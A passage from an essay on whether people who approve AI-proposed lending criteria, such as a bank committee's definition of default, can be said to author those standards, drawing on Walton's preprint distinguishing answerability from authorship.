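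The argument that humans designed the system is weaker on the question of who set the criteria. Suppose there are four reasonable definitions of default, ten sets of features and six thresholds, which makes 240 possible designs. In the first year, the committee picks one of the 240. In the fourth, the agent proposes one design, and the committee can accept or reject it. Rejecting it leaves the agent 239 others to choose from. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, and "permission" describes the committee's role better than "design".

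The committee could rule out 180 designs, leaving 60, by telling the agent beforehand that "default" must mean never repaying the full sum. It could also ask to see the ten best designs, with the applicants each would refuse, and choose among them. If the committee does either, it contributes more than permission. A real agent might propose a definition of default that nobody had listed, which would make conditions harder to write but human review of the definition more important.

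### Answering for a standard that nobody set

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, distinguishes being answerable for an outcome from having authored the standards behind it, which can help describe what is missing in the fourth year. His example is a recruiter who uses a system trained to predict "high performers". She can overrule it, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But neither she nor anyone else at the firm considered what should count as high performance, because the firm bought a product with a built-in definition. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Walton runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses.

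Authorship, in Walton's sense, requires someone to exercise judgment in choosing the system's purpose, setting standards for its outputs, checking those outputs, accepting an output as a basis for action, and settling the final form, for which someone is answerable. It doesn't require that person to do the work. Walton discloses that AI models helped draft his paper and states that he is answerable for its final form.

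A person can author a standard without having invented it. A doctor takes her standards from her profession, but she adopts them by joining a practice that holds her to them. Walton contrasts this with procurement, in which a firm acquires a standard because it came with the product. Suppose the bank's committee asks why the agent defined default as "90 days late", considers "never repaying the full sum", and keeps the agent's definition because late payments cost the bank money. The committee has then adopted the definition, and it no longer matters much that an AI system proposed it. If the members approve the model without noticing that it contains a definition of default, they are answerable for the refusals but have not authored the standard that produced them.

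This test doesn't fully support either side. People can count as having set criteria that AI systems devised, which helps those who think design can remain human when it is automated. But deciding to fund and deploy a system isn't enough to pass. People can also fail the test without any AI in the design process, as the makers of the health software arguably did. Walton accepts that the failure is old, but he thinks fluent AI makes it easier to commit and harder to see, because people are less likely to ask what standard was applied when an answer looks finished.

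He also holds that the standards for judging a model's output must come from outside that model, since otherwise the model certifies itself. Training on AI feedback formally meets this condition because people write the principles. It does so less well when the grader is a copy of the model in training, because the same model then interprets the principles both when producing answers and when grading them. The software company could reduce this problem by having experienced officers decide a few hundred objections themselves and testing both models against their decisions.

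The main practical difficulty is telling adoption from approval, because both can leave the same signature. A reasonable test would be to ask the committee which alternatives it rejected and why. Walton's account also has some internal tension, because he writes that someone who set the purpose and standards can be answerable without being near the moment of action, yet he wants each decision to be checked and accepted anew. The tenant settled every detail of the standing order, but nobody accepts the March payment anew. Walton treats authorship as a matter of degree, so he could call the payment partly authored. He would have to place the bank's 9,000 automatic letters lower, even if the committee had debated every word of the definition of default, because nobody checked or accepted any of them.
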